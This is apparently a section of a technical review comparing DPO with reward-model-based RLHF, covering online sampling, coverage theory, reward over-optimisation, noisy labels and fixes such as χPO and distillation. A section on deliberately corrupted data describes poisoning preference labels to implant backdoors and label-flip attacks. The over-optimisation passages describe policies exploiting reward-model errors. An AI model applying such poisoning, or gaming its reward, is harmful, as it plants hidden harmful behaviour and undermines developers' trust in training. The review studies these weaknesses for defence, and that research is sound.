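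Fresh samples are less useful when the model that labels them is poor. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) studied training in which a small, weak model labels data for a stronger one. It warns that this may work badly online unless the weak model is also updated, because the policy's responses move away from those the weak model was trained on. Tang and colleagues saw the start of this problem even with a reasonable preference model, which became less accurate as online training went on but still ranked responses better than the policies did.

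### Poor coverage and weak control

One explanation for the value of fresh samples is that they let training control the KL divergence properly. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, made this precise. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, and define global coverage as a limit C on how much more often any policy could write any response:

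π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C, for every policy, prompt and response

Let J(π) be the RLHF objective, the true reward minus the KL penalty, and π* the policy that maximises it. Suppose that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, with an average squared error of at most ε. If global coverage holds, then

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ constant × C √ε

If it does not hold, a DPO policy can meet the same standard of accuracy and still have J = −∞.

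RLHF has a weaker requirement. If its reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. The analysis only has to cover policies within that limit, so the same bound holds with a smaller constant, C_local, in place of C.

A small example shows why DPO needs the stronger condition. Suppose responses A and B both have a reward of 0, and the reference model generates each half the time and never generates a third response, C. If a policy generates A and B 45.2 per cent of the time each, its implicit reward for both is −0.01 when β = 0.1. The error is only 0.01, and it doesn't affect the DPO loss because it is the same for A and B. But the policy also generates C 9.5 per cent of the time, and the KL divergence is infinite because the reference model gives C zero probability.

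Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model's probability for C were one in a trillion, the policy's KL penalty would be only 0.23, and the harm would depend on how bad C is. RLHF with rewards between −1 and 1 could multiply the probability of C by at most e^20, or about 485 million, which would leave it below 0.05 per cent. This protection weakens quickly as β falls. With β = 0.05 the limit is e^40, which is too large to constrain C's probability. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the counterexample would apply to RLHF if a reward model could give C an unlimited score. Developers commonly clip or normalise reward scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

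DPO can also cope with worse coverage than the theorem suggests, because what a language model learns from some responses carries over to others. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the best one is missing from the data. Suppose the first is the best, and labellers prefer the second to the third. Training then moves the policy's parameters in the direction (½, −½), which raises the first response most. If the three responses start out equally likely and the parameters move by twice that amount, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The chosen response has become less likely only because the better, unseen response has gained probability.

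To test whether weak KL control causes DPO to do worse, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty computed on the policy's own fresh samples, which required neither new labels nor a reward model. (Their method, HyPO, is unrelated to the HyPO that clips the reference model.) On Reddit summaries, the penalty raised the win rate of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent and cut its KL divergence by 40 per cent. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and the KL divergence fell by 29 per cent. Both win rates were still below published results for PPO. Fresh samples therefore seem to help even without labels, but controlling the KL divergence does not close the whole gap with PPO.

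Swamy and colleagues agree that weak control contributes, but give further reasons why it can't be the full explanation. SimPO does well with no reference model. Online training also does better on some tasks where staying near the reference model hardly matters. Their last reason, that their own online and offline runs used the same penalty, is less persuasive, because the same formula controls the policy much better when the responses in the data come from the policy itself.

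Fresh samples may also make each label more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated rounds of online DPO for a simple class of policies in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so its next samples cover the relevant responses better, and the labels on them reduce the remaining error faster. Let R now be the distance between the starting policy and the best one, ε the acceptable error, and C a measure of how badly the starting policy covers the best policy's responses. Offline learning needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons, while online DPO needs on the order of R²/ε² or C log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, offline learning needs a million comparisons and online DPO needs about 46,000.

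Kim and colleagues assume that every fresh pair gets a label that follows the true preferences. A reward model trained on old comparisons cannot provide such labels, and they note that the policy would then converge to the reward model's preferences instead. In their analysis, the samples determine how fast the policy learns the preferences of whatever judge labels them.

### Easier optimisation and broader data

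Fresh samples might also make it easier to search for a good policy, even if they add no information. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, which is easier to solve with extra squares filled in, even though the original squares already determine the answer. To test this, they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. This barely helped, raising the win rate from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent with the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 per cent with the larger one. But the extra samples came from the same starting policy, so the test doesn't show whether fresher samples would make optimisation easier.

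Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. The human comparisons of Reddit summaries include responses from many models, and perhaps only a reward model can make good use of that variety. The experiment with GPT-4o's labels is evidence against this, because the second, online round still added 8.4 points even though all the data came from a single model.

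Varied data surely favour the reward model on some problems. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze in the earlier version of their paper. A reward model can learn from almost any comparison between a path that reaches the exit and one that doesn't, but a policy needs comparisons that cover every cell, because it has to learn which way to turn in each one.

### Is judging simpler than writing?

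Swamy and colleagues' own explanation extends the maze example. Many tasks have a generation-verification gap, meaning a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. If summaries are also easier to judge than to write, the reward function is simple and the best policy is complicated.

This alone would not favour RLHF, because the equivalence theorem implies that the two routes reach the same policies if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. But large neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest that the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and that reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. RLHF only has to choose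 among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO chooses among all policies, including many that fit the recorded comparisons equally well but are optimal only for complicated rewards.

They prove that, if the second stage is exact and the policy class contains the best policy for each simple reward, RLHF returns the policy that maximum likelihood would choose from among those best policies. The theorem does not show whether real reward models are simple. As evidence that they are, the paper reports that a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. Making the policy larger did improve the summaries.

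If this explanation is right, online DPO should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, there is almost no planning, so the policy should be about as simple as the reward. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. Offline DPO won 21.9 per cent of comparisons, and a round of online DPO raised this to only 23.2.
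- **ROUGE-L scoring.** ROUGE-L measures how many words of a hidden human summary appear, in the same order, in the model's summary. To compute it exactly, a reward model would need to know every hidden summary, and a policy with that knowledge could simply copy them. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

Both results came out as Swamy and colleagues predicted, and few explanations in this debate have been tested so directly. But each result also has another plausible explanation. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset can cover them much better, which means Song and colleagues' theory would also predict a smaller gap. Coverage doesn't explain the ROUGE-L result, because those summaries had their usual length. But the reward model in that test could not see the text that determined the score, so it was probably a poor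 judge. If online DPO depends on a good judge, it should fail on this task whether or not good judges are usually simple.

Swamy and colleagues also expect larger gaps on tasks that need longer planning, such as long conversations or robotics. This is worth testing, but coverage also gets worse as responses grow longer, so poorer coverage could also explain a larger gap. A more decisive test would vary the complexity of the reward while holding response length and the reward model's accuracy fixed.

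### Judging without learning to write

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can recognise correct responses without the policy learning to generate them reliably. They therefore object to the idea that implicit rewards judge badly because DPO must also learn to generate good responses. In their proof, the implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, even if training multiplies the policy's chance of giving a correct response by no more than e^(δ/β). With β = 1 and δ = 2, the factor is 7.4. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may solve it only about seven times in a billion and still recognise every correct solution.

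Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known efficient method always finds one. They trained Pythia-1B to score correct routes above incorrect ones, once as an explicit reward model and once with an implicit reward. On new networks, the implicit reward scored the correct route higher 99.3 per cent of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0 per cent. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

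This result refutes the claim that an implicit reward can judge well only if its policy can also write well. It also weakens part of the account by Swamy and colleagues, who argue that DPO's reward fits held-out comparisons less well because it has to represent something as complicated as a generator. If so, the implicit reward should have done much worse than the explicit one on a task where judging is far easier than writing, but it did slightly better.

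The main part of their hypothesis still stands, because it concerns the policy that training produces. Razin and colleagues did not train a policy against either reward, so they did not test whether the two-stage method would have produced more correct routes than DPO. The hypothesis is also about limited data, and a test in which both rewards end up almost perfect reveals little about how many comparisons each one needed. If anything, the result shows that a DPO-trained model's accuracy in judging routes guarantees little about the routes it generates. Razin and colleagues prefer a token-level explanation for the implicit reward's mistakes, which is compatible with the main part of the hypothesis. A reward model that generalises better to new wording would label fresh samples more accurately, whether or not the true reward is simple.

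### Do fresh samples reduce forgetting?

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing abilities, and fresh samples may limit the damage. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language and robotics models. When both performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task. Many policies can solve the same task, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training on the policy's own samples favours those closest to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it.

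They did not test DPO. If forgetting under DPO also follows the KL divergence, offline DPO should forget more than versions that use fresh samples to control the divergence, such as the one Song and colleagues tried. That is a reasonable guess, but unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO has a reference model in its loss.

Fresh samples alone do not prevent forgetting. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their Llama model with online DPO on only general instructions, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Training on both instructions and mathematics raised it to 57.3 per cent, and the model scored 65.6 on AlpacaEval, slightly higher than after training on only instructions.

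## When is the explicit reward model the weaker choice?

RLHF becomes the weaker choice when its reward model scores fresh samples too inaccurately. He et al. describe a trade-off in which DPO learns from real human labels on old responses, while RLHF learns from a reward model's estimates for new ones. A small or poorly matched reward model is inaccurate from the start, and even a good one becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the training data.

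### How optimisation finds a reward model's mistakes

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally. Responses that score 4 points above average are then only 2 points better than average, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Half of the gain in score is error, but the responses still improve. Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved random error of this kind slows progress but never reverses it.

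Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes, which can happen when the reward model favours length. If the preference pairs contain only answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer answer is usually better, the reward model may learn to raise the score for every extra word. This improves the policy's answers up to 300 words. The reward model has no data on longer answers, and it keeps raising the score long after the extra words have stopped helping readers.

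To measure the rise and fall without paying for human labels, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, on which they trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve that later fitted DPO as well. Under best-of-N selection, it followed

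R(d) = d · (a − b d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any sooner. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve quality at a given divergence and worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

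How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward of roughly

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true rewards. Once K exceeds log(pM), increasing it further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. If p is 1, this threshold is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore allows about twice the divergence and raises the limit on reward by only 40 per cent.

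Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's dependence on M using labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest reward model they trained, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best achievable reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M. Log M did almost as well as √(log M), at 99.0 per cent. The pattern persisted when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, although doing so changed about a third of the labels.

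The theoretical limit applies to any method that learns from the same comparisons, including DPO, so it isn't a reason to prefer either DPO or an explicit reward model. It also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so nothing learned about one carries over to another. Real models generalise between responses, so the formula's good fit is more surprising than it would be if that assumption held.

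### Reward models on unfamiliar text

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, putting quotation marks around it or renaming variables in code. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a reward model they trained themselves and the number of points it lost from paraphrasing alone.

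| | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Loss from paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 |

In Wu and colleagues' tests, edits stranger than paraphrasing caused most of the loss in accuracy, except on safety. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy about as much as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where explicit and implicit rewards lost nearly the same amount. Wu and colleagues compared only explicit reward models and language models acting as judges, so their results don't show that DPO's implicit reward would have been more robust.

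A flaw in RewardBench may explain why explicit reward models scored suspiciously well on its maths pairs in Razin and colleagues' tests. Every correct solution has its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built mostly from people's unpublished requests to chatbots. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop may come from the format, because models must usually pick the one good response from four rather than from two. A reward model that ranks the good response above each bad one 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pick it out of four only 73 per cent of the time. The low scores on following exact instructions,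 such as answering without a certain letter, are harder to attribute to the format. The best overall model scored 66.3 per cent on these, and most of the other leading models scored below 55.

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 different reward models, which allows a comparison with DPO. Every run started from Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter fine-tuned model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The existing DPO version of Tulu 3 scored 60.3. With a reward model of at least moderate accuracy, PPO reached about the same score, and its best run did slightly better. More accurate reward models brought little further gain.

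Malik and colleagues found that PPO did much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Because of these mismatches, several of the most accurate reward models barely improved the policy. So a developer who downloads the highest-ranked reward model and uses it to train a policy from a different base model may well do worse than with DPO. The comparison also favoured PPO, because they reported the best checkpoint from several settings.

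One defence against exploitation of a reward model is to train several and distrust responses on which they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce exploitation without eliminating it. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, and models trained on the same labels are likely to share a bias towards longer responses.

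Another defence is to retrain the reward model periodically. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds and training a new reward model for each would add b · d · log k to the true score. This assumes a and b stay the same from round to round.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, used the two-player game again without collecting new labels. They trained the reward model to give lower scores to whatever best-of-N selection picked, while still fitting the recorded preferences. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-N selection against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. PPO could then run without a KL penalty and generally matched or beat DPO. Much of the weakness therefore comes from leaving the reward model fixed while training pushes the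 policy towards its errors.

### What 10 per cent of wrong labels does

Wrong labels enter both routes through the same logistic loss. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a careless process then flips 10 per cent of the labels at random. By a formula that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use, A will win in the data with probability

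0.9 p + 0.1 (1 − p)

The table shows the effect for four true differences in reward, assuming a very large number of labels for each pair.

| True reward gap | True win rate of A | Recorded win rate of A | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 89.97% | 2.19 |

An explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward both learn the gap in the last column. In the second row, with β = 1 and a reference model that produces A and B equally often, clean labels would lead both methods to produce A 88 per cent of the time, and the flipped labels reduce this to 80 per cent.

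Flipped labels don't change which response looks better, as long as fewer than half are flipped. But they compress large gaps, because with 10 per cent of labels flipped, no learned gap can exceed log 9, or 2.20. A response that is worse by 8 then looks only slightly worse than one that is worse by 4. This matters most for rare but very harmful responses.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) makes the same connection for linear models. Learning from preferences becomes logistic regression if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, or if the policy's log-probabilities are such a sum plus a constant for each prompt. Corrupted labels then cause harm by shifting the estimated weights, whether the developer fits an explicit reward model or uses DPO.

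With limited data, either method may still outperform the other. Stopping training early can keep a reward model from memorising incorrect labels, but if those labels still cause it to overrate some responses, reinforcement learning will train the policy to produce them.

### Experiments with noisy labels

Chowdhury and colleagues compared DPO directly with PPO, which used an explicit reward model. They had GPT-2-large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, with scores near 1 for positive reviews. After training on 10,000 clean pairs, both DPO and PPO averaged 0.99. When the researchers flipped 40 per cent of the labels, DPO's average fell to 0.88 and PPO's to 0.78.

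This is weak evidence for DPO. The reported standard deviations, 0.32 and 0.41, are what we would expect if nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1. They measure the spread between reviews, so we can't use them to judge how much the averages would change if the researchers trained the models again. DPO's average also fell from 0.93 after 200 training steps to 0.72 after 400, then rose to 0.88. PPO would have scored higher if Chowdhury and colleagues had stopped DPO at 400 steps. Few real preference datasets have 40% of their labels wrong on such an easy question.

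DPO coped better with randomly flipped labels on ordinary preference data. The table gives its win rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs, from *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025).

| Labels flipped | None | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |

Losing 5 points when 40 per cent of the labels are wrong is a small loss, and it fits the calculation above, in which random flips weaken preferences without reversing them. The loss should grow faster as the flip rate approaches one half, where no signal remains. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports this pattern. Below a noise rate of 30 per cent, 10 more points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points, but above 40 per cent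 they could lower it by 20 to 30.

DPO does not always tolerate labelling errors well. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO and SimPO were the most sensitive of the methods tested when the chance of a flipped label varied from pair to pair. Errors that all favour the same kind of response are worse because they don't cancel out. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback data in which 30 per cent of the pairs favoured much longer responses. The DPO-trained model won only 36 per cent of comparisons with the fine-tuned model. None of these experiments included RLHF, and a reward model trained on the same pairs would probably have learned to favour length too.

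### Deliberately corrupted data

The best-known comparison of attacks in which someone chooses which preference labels to change found DPO more vulnerable than PPO-based training. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) studied backdoors, which make a model behave harmfully when a prompt contains a secret trigger. It reported that corrupting as little as 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to implant a backdoor with DPO, whereas PPO-based training required at least 4 per cent.

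The eightfold difference is not a controlled measurement, because the figure for PPO came from earlier work and the attack on DPO gained much of its efficiency by selecting the most influential pairs. A similar selection might have lowered the figure for PPO too. Still, DPO is plausibly more exposed because it trains directly on the harmful response in a corrupted pair. Under RLHF, the reward model may learn to score that response highly, but reinforcement learning can make it more common only if the policy samples something like it, which a well-behaved policy rarely does.

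An attacker who flips preference labels can exploit the loss in the same way under DPO and explicit reward modelling. Suppose the policy already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 2. A correct label pulls the policy in the right direction with a weight of 0.12, while a flipped label pulls it in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.88. The two weights add up to 1 at any margin, so flipping the label always changes the training signal by the same total amount. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds on this property, which lets an attacker calculate the effect of each flip in advance if the model is linear in fixed features. An explicit reward model that is linear in fixed features has the same property.

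Afzali and colleagues measured how harmful DPO's responses became when 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the data had labels that favoured the more harmful response. The scores were 3.51, 3.64 and 3.67, where higher is worse. Tripling the share of corrupted labels made little difference, perhaps because the first 5 per cent had already caused most of the harm, but that is a guess without a score for clean data. A conclusive comparison of DPO with training on an explicit reward model would start both from the same model, corrupt the same pairs for both, and design attacks separately for each.

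### When DPO is the better use of a budget

DPO took about 40 per cent less computing time than GRPO in He and colleagues' experiments. Memory can matter more than time, because a developer without enough of it can't train the model at all. PPO usually keeps four networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. As a rough rule, a network in training takes 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one takes 2. With 7 billion parameters in each network, PPO needs about 252 gigabytes before counting the text being processed, and DPO needs 126. GRPO has no value network, so it needs only about 140. Its main remaining disadvantage in computing is the time it spends generating responses.

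Tuning multiplies this computation, since each new setting for reinforcement learning requires generating responses again. Results may also vary more between runs. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained LLaMA-3.1-8B for helpfulness three times each with DPO and PPO, then compared how the weights changed. The average similarity between runs was 0.998 for DPO and 0.925 for PPO, where 1 means that the weights moved in exactly the same direction. The paper suggests that PPO may be sensitive to noise in the reward, but PPO also samples its own training responses at random, which would make runs differ even with a perfect reward.

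A developer who can do only a few runs therefore has good reason to choose DPO, especially if the policy needs to change only a little, since DPO had the higher win rate at low KL divergence. Shi and colleagues' theory predicts that DPO will also do better when the reward model is much weaker than the policy, which is another good reason to choose it.

A small preference dataset is a weaker reason to avoid an explicit reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that training on the same data four times didn't help. But DPO would have to learn from the same few comparisons, and in Shi and colleagues' tests the explicit reward model's lead grew as the data shrank. Newer base models also learn from less data, since Razin and colleagues used only 2,000 chat pairs to train explicit reward models that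 did far better than chance.

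## Can robustness be restored without the full reward-model pipeline?

In theory, much of the robustness can be restored without the full pipeline. When the preference data don't determine a response's reward, DPO can assign it any value consistent with the data, including one that is far too high. Several fixes make training more conservative about such responses, and the simplest adds one supervised term to the DPO loss.

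### Collapsing the game with its pessimism kept

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a game in which the reward model works against the policy:

max over π, min over r, of η · ( E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r)

Here y is the policy's response, y₀ is a baseline response, and L(r) is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the recorded pairs. The reward model is trained to score the policy's responses below the baseline, but L(r) rises if its scores contradict the labels. Training can therefore lower only the scores that the data don't determine, so a policy that relies on responses unlike any in the data scores poorly. The number η sets how much weight training gives to scoring the policy's responses below the baseline.

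Played literally, this game needs two networks. Three steps reduce it to one. The first is to swap the order of play, so that the reward model moves before the policy:

min over r, max over π, of the same expression

This leaves the value unchanged if the set of reward functions is suitably convex. By DPO's derivation, the policy's best reply is π_r, with a value of β log Z(x), which leaves a problem in r alone:

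min over r, of η · E[ β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀) ] + L(r)

The last step writes the reward in terms of its best policy, r(x, y₀) = β log( π_r(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x) ) + β log Z(x). The two log Z terms cancel, the reference model's part is a constant, and L(r) turns into the DPO loss. What remains to minimise is

DPO loss − ηβ · E[ log π(y₀ | x) ]

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline in their experiments, so the method is DPO plus imitation of those responses.

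Imitation amounts to pessimism here because probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of responses that the data cover lowers that of all others. The DPO loss is the same for policies that give a chosen response probabilities of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, provided the odds over the rejected response are equal. The imitation loss for these policies is 0.22, 0.92 and 1.61, so the combined loss is lowest for the policy that has not moved probability to unrated responses.

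Pessimism has to come from the objective, and the reduction shows that merging the policy and the reward model doesn't remove it. The merger therefore doesn't explain DPO's lack of pessimism. Ordinary RLHF isn't pessimistic either, because its reward model is trained only to fit the labels.

However, imitation does not reduce overconfidence in a label. If the model trains on only one comparison, labelled as favouring A over B, both loss terms push the probability of A towards 1, even if the label is wrong.

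The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy that the data cover well. With N comparisons and rewards between 0 and R, its shortfall in true reward is at most of order

(1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) / √N

where C measures how much an error in reward differences on the data can grow when the other policy's responses replace the recorded ones. The data need not cover bad policies. The theorem also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the policy can represent any distribution over the responses the reference model might produce. The constants are large. With R = 4 and 60,000 comparisons, the bound is above 7, although no policy can fall short by more than 4. The theorem is therefore useful for how the error shrinks with more data, not as a forecast of its size.

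Liu and colleagues extend the result to new prompts by multiplying the error by the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. If cooking questions make up 1 per cent of the training prompts and 20 per cent of the test prompts, this factor is at least 20. If a test subject is absent from training, the factor is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

They tested the method on two models with about 7 billion parameters. The imitation term kept the chosen responses clearly more likely than under DPO, but the answers improved only slightly. On held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new method to DPO in 56 per cent of comparisons for the Mistral-based model and 54 per cent for the Gemma-based one. With 150 comparisons each, the standard error is about 4 points. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2 to 23.3 per cent for the Mistral-based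 model and from 15.4 to 15.5 per cent for the Gemma-based one.

### Where the reduction can fail

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object to swapping the order of play. The swap requires convexity, which they call unrealistic for language models, and they prove that DPO with an imitation term loses its guarantee without convexity.

In their example, the reference model gives a safe response half the time, and that response has a reward of 0.5. The model also gives a common bad response with a reward of 0 and two rare responses, P and Q, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. The developer knows that one of P and Q has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14 per cent chance that neither appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may favour Q when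 P is the good response.

The imitation term can't break this tie, because the policies for the two rewards produce the safe response equally often. A convex class would also contain the average of the two rewards, which scores P and Q at 0.5 each. The imitation term would select this average because its policy produces the safe response more often.

This proves that the theorem needs its assumption, but it is weaker evidence about real training, because a class with only two reward functions is an extreme case and a large network can probably come close to representing the average of two rewards.

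### A penalty that grows faster

Huang and colleagues' own fix, χPO, penalises departures from the reference model more heavily. Its chi-squared penalty averages the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. For a response 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty is 1,000β instead of KL's 6.9β.

Chi-squared suits the problem because it limits how large reward errors can become as the policy moves away from the reference model. Suppose the learned reward has a typical error of ε on the reference model's responses. On another policy's responses, the average error is at most of order ε√C, where C is now the average of π/π_ref under that policy. Penalising C therefore discourages the policy from relying on scores that may be wrong.

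To turn this into a DPO-style loss, Huang and colleagues repeat DPO's derivation with a mixture of both penalties. Pure chi-squared could set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward could not then be recovered from the policy. Keeping some KL prevents this. With z = π/π_ref, the loss is

−log σ( β(z⁺ + log z⁺) − β(z⁻ + log z⁻) )

where DPO has only the logarithms. The method also clips the margin. The best policy under the mixed penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 21 instead of 485 million.

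The table applies both methods to the example with P and Q, assuming that training has wrongly settled on Q.

| | Safe response | Q (true reward 0) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| DPO, β = 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| χPO, β = 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.002 | 0.43 |

With a well-chosen β, DPO does nearly as well as χPO in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO fails for every β in a more elaborate one.

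In Huang and colleagues' main theorem, χPO needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to come within ε of a chosen policy, where C depends only on that policy. DPO's requirement depends on the largest C of any policy in the class. In the example, C is 2 for always giving the safe response and 2,000 for always giving P. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a bounded implicit reward and a policy class that contains the best policy for the mixed penalty. The ideal β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. They also prove that for general preferences, which may be cyclic, no method can achieve a guarantee that depends only on the chosen policy's C.

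They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The two methods are indistinguishable at DPO's usual setting (first row). χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to poor settings, which is valuable to a developer who can do only a few runs. At β = 0.05, it still lost more than 8 points when trained for four passes instead of one, so it reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it. One reason may be that z is negligible once a response is much less likely than under the reference model. If this happens to both responses in a pair, χPO's loss is almost the same as DPO's.

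### Distilling an explicit reward model

A developer can also keep the reward model and drop only the reinforcement learning. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train an explicit reward model r on the preference pairs, then train the policy so that its implicit reward reproduces the gaps between r's scores:

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh )²

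Here h is again the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of y₁ over y₂. On a pair with one label, DPO pushes βh towards infinity. Distillation gives βh a finite target that differs from pair to pair, whereas IPO's target is the same for every pair. If the reward model scores A only 0.3 above B, the policy learns only a slight preference for A, even if the one person who labelled the pair chose A.

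The reward model can be larger than the policy and can score every pair in advance, so policy training is almost as simple as in DPO, and the pairs need no human labels. Fisch and colleagues prove that the distillation loss is lowest at RLHF's best policy for the same reward, provided the policy can represent any distribution and the pairs cover every possible response. Without full coverage, distillation sets the relative odds of the two responses in each recorded pair, but the policy can still move probability to responses outside the data.

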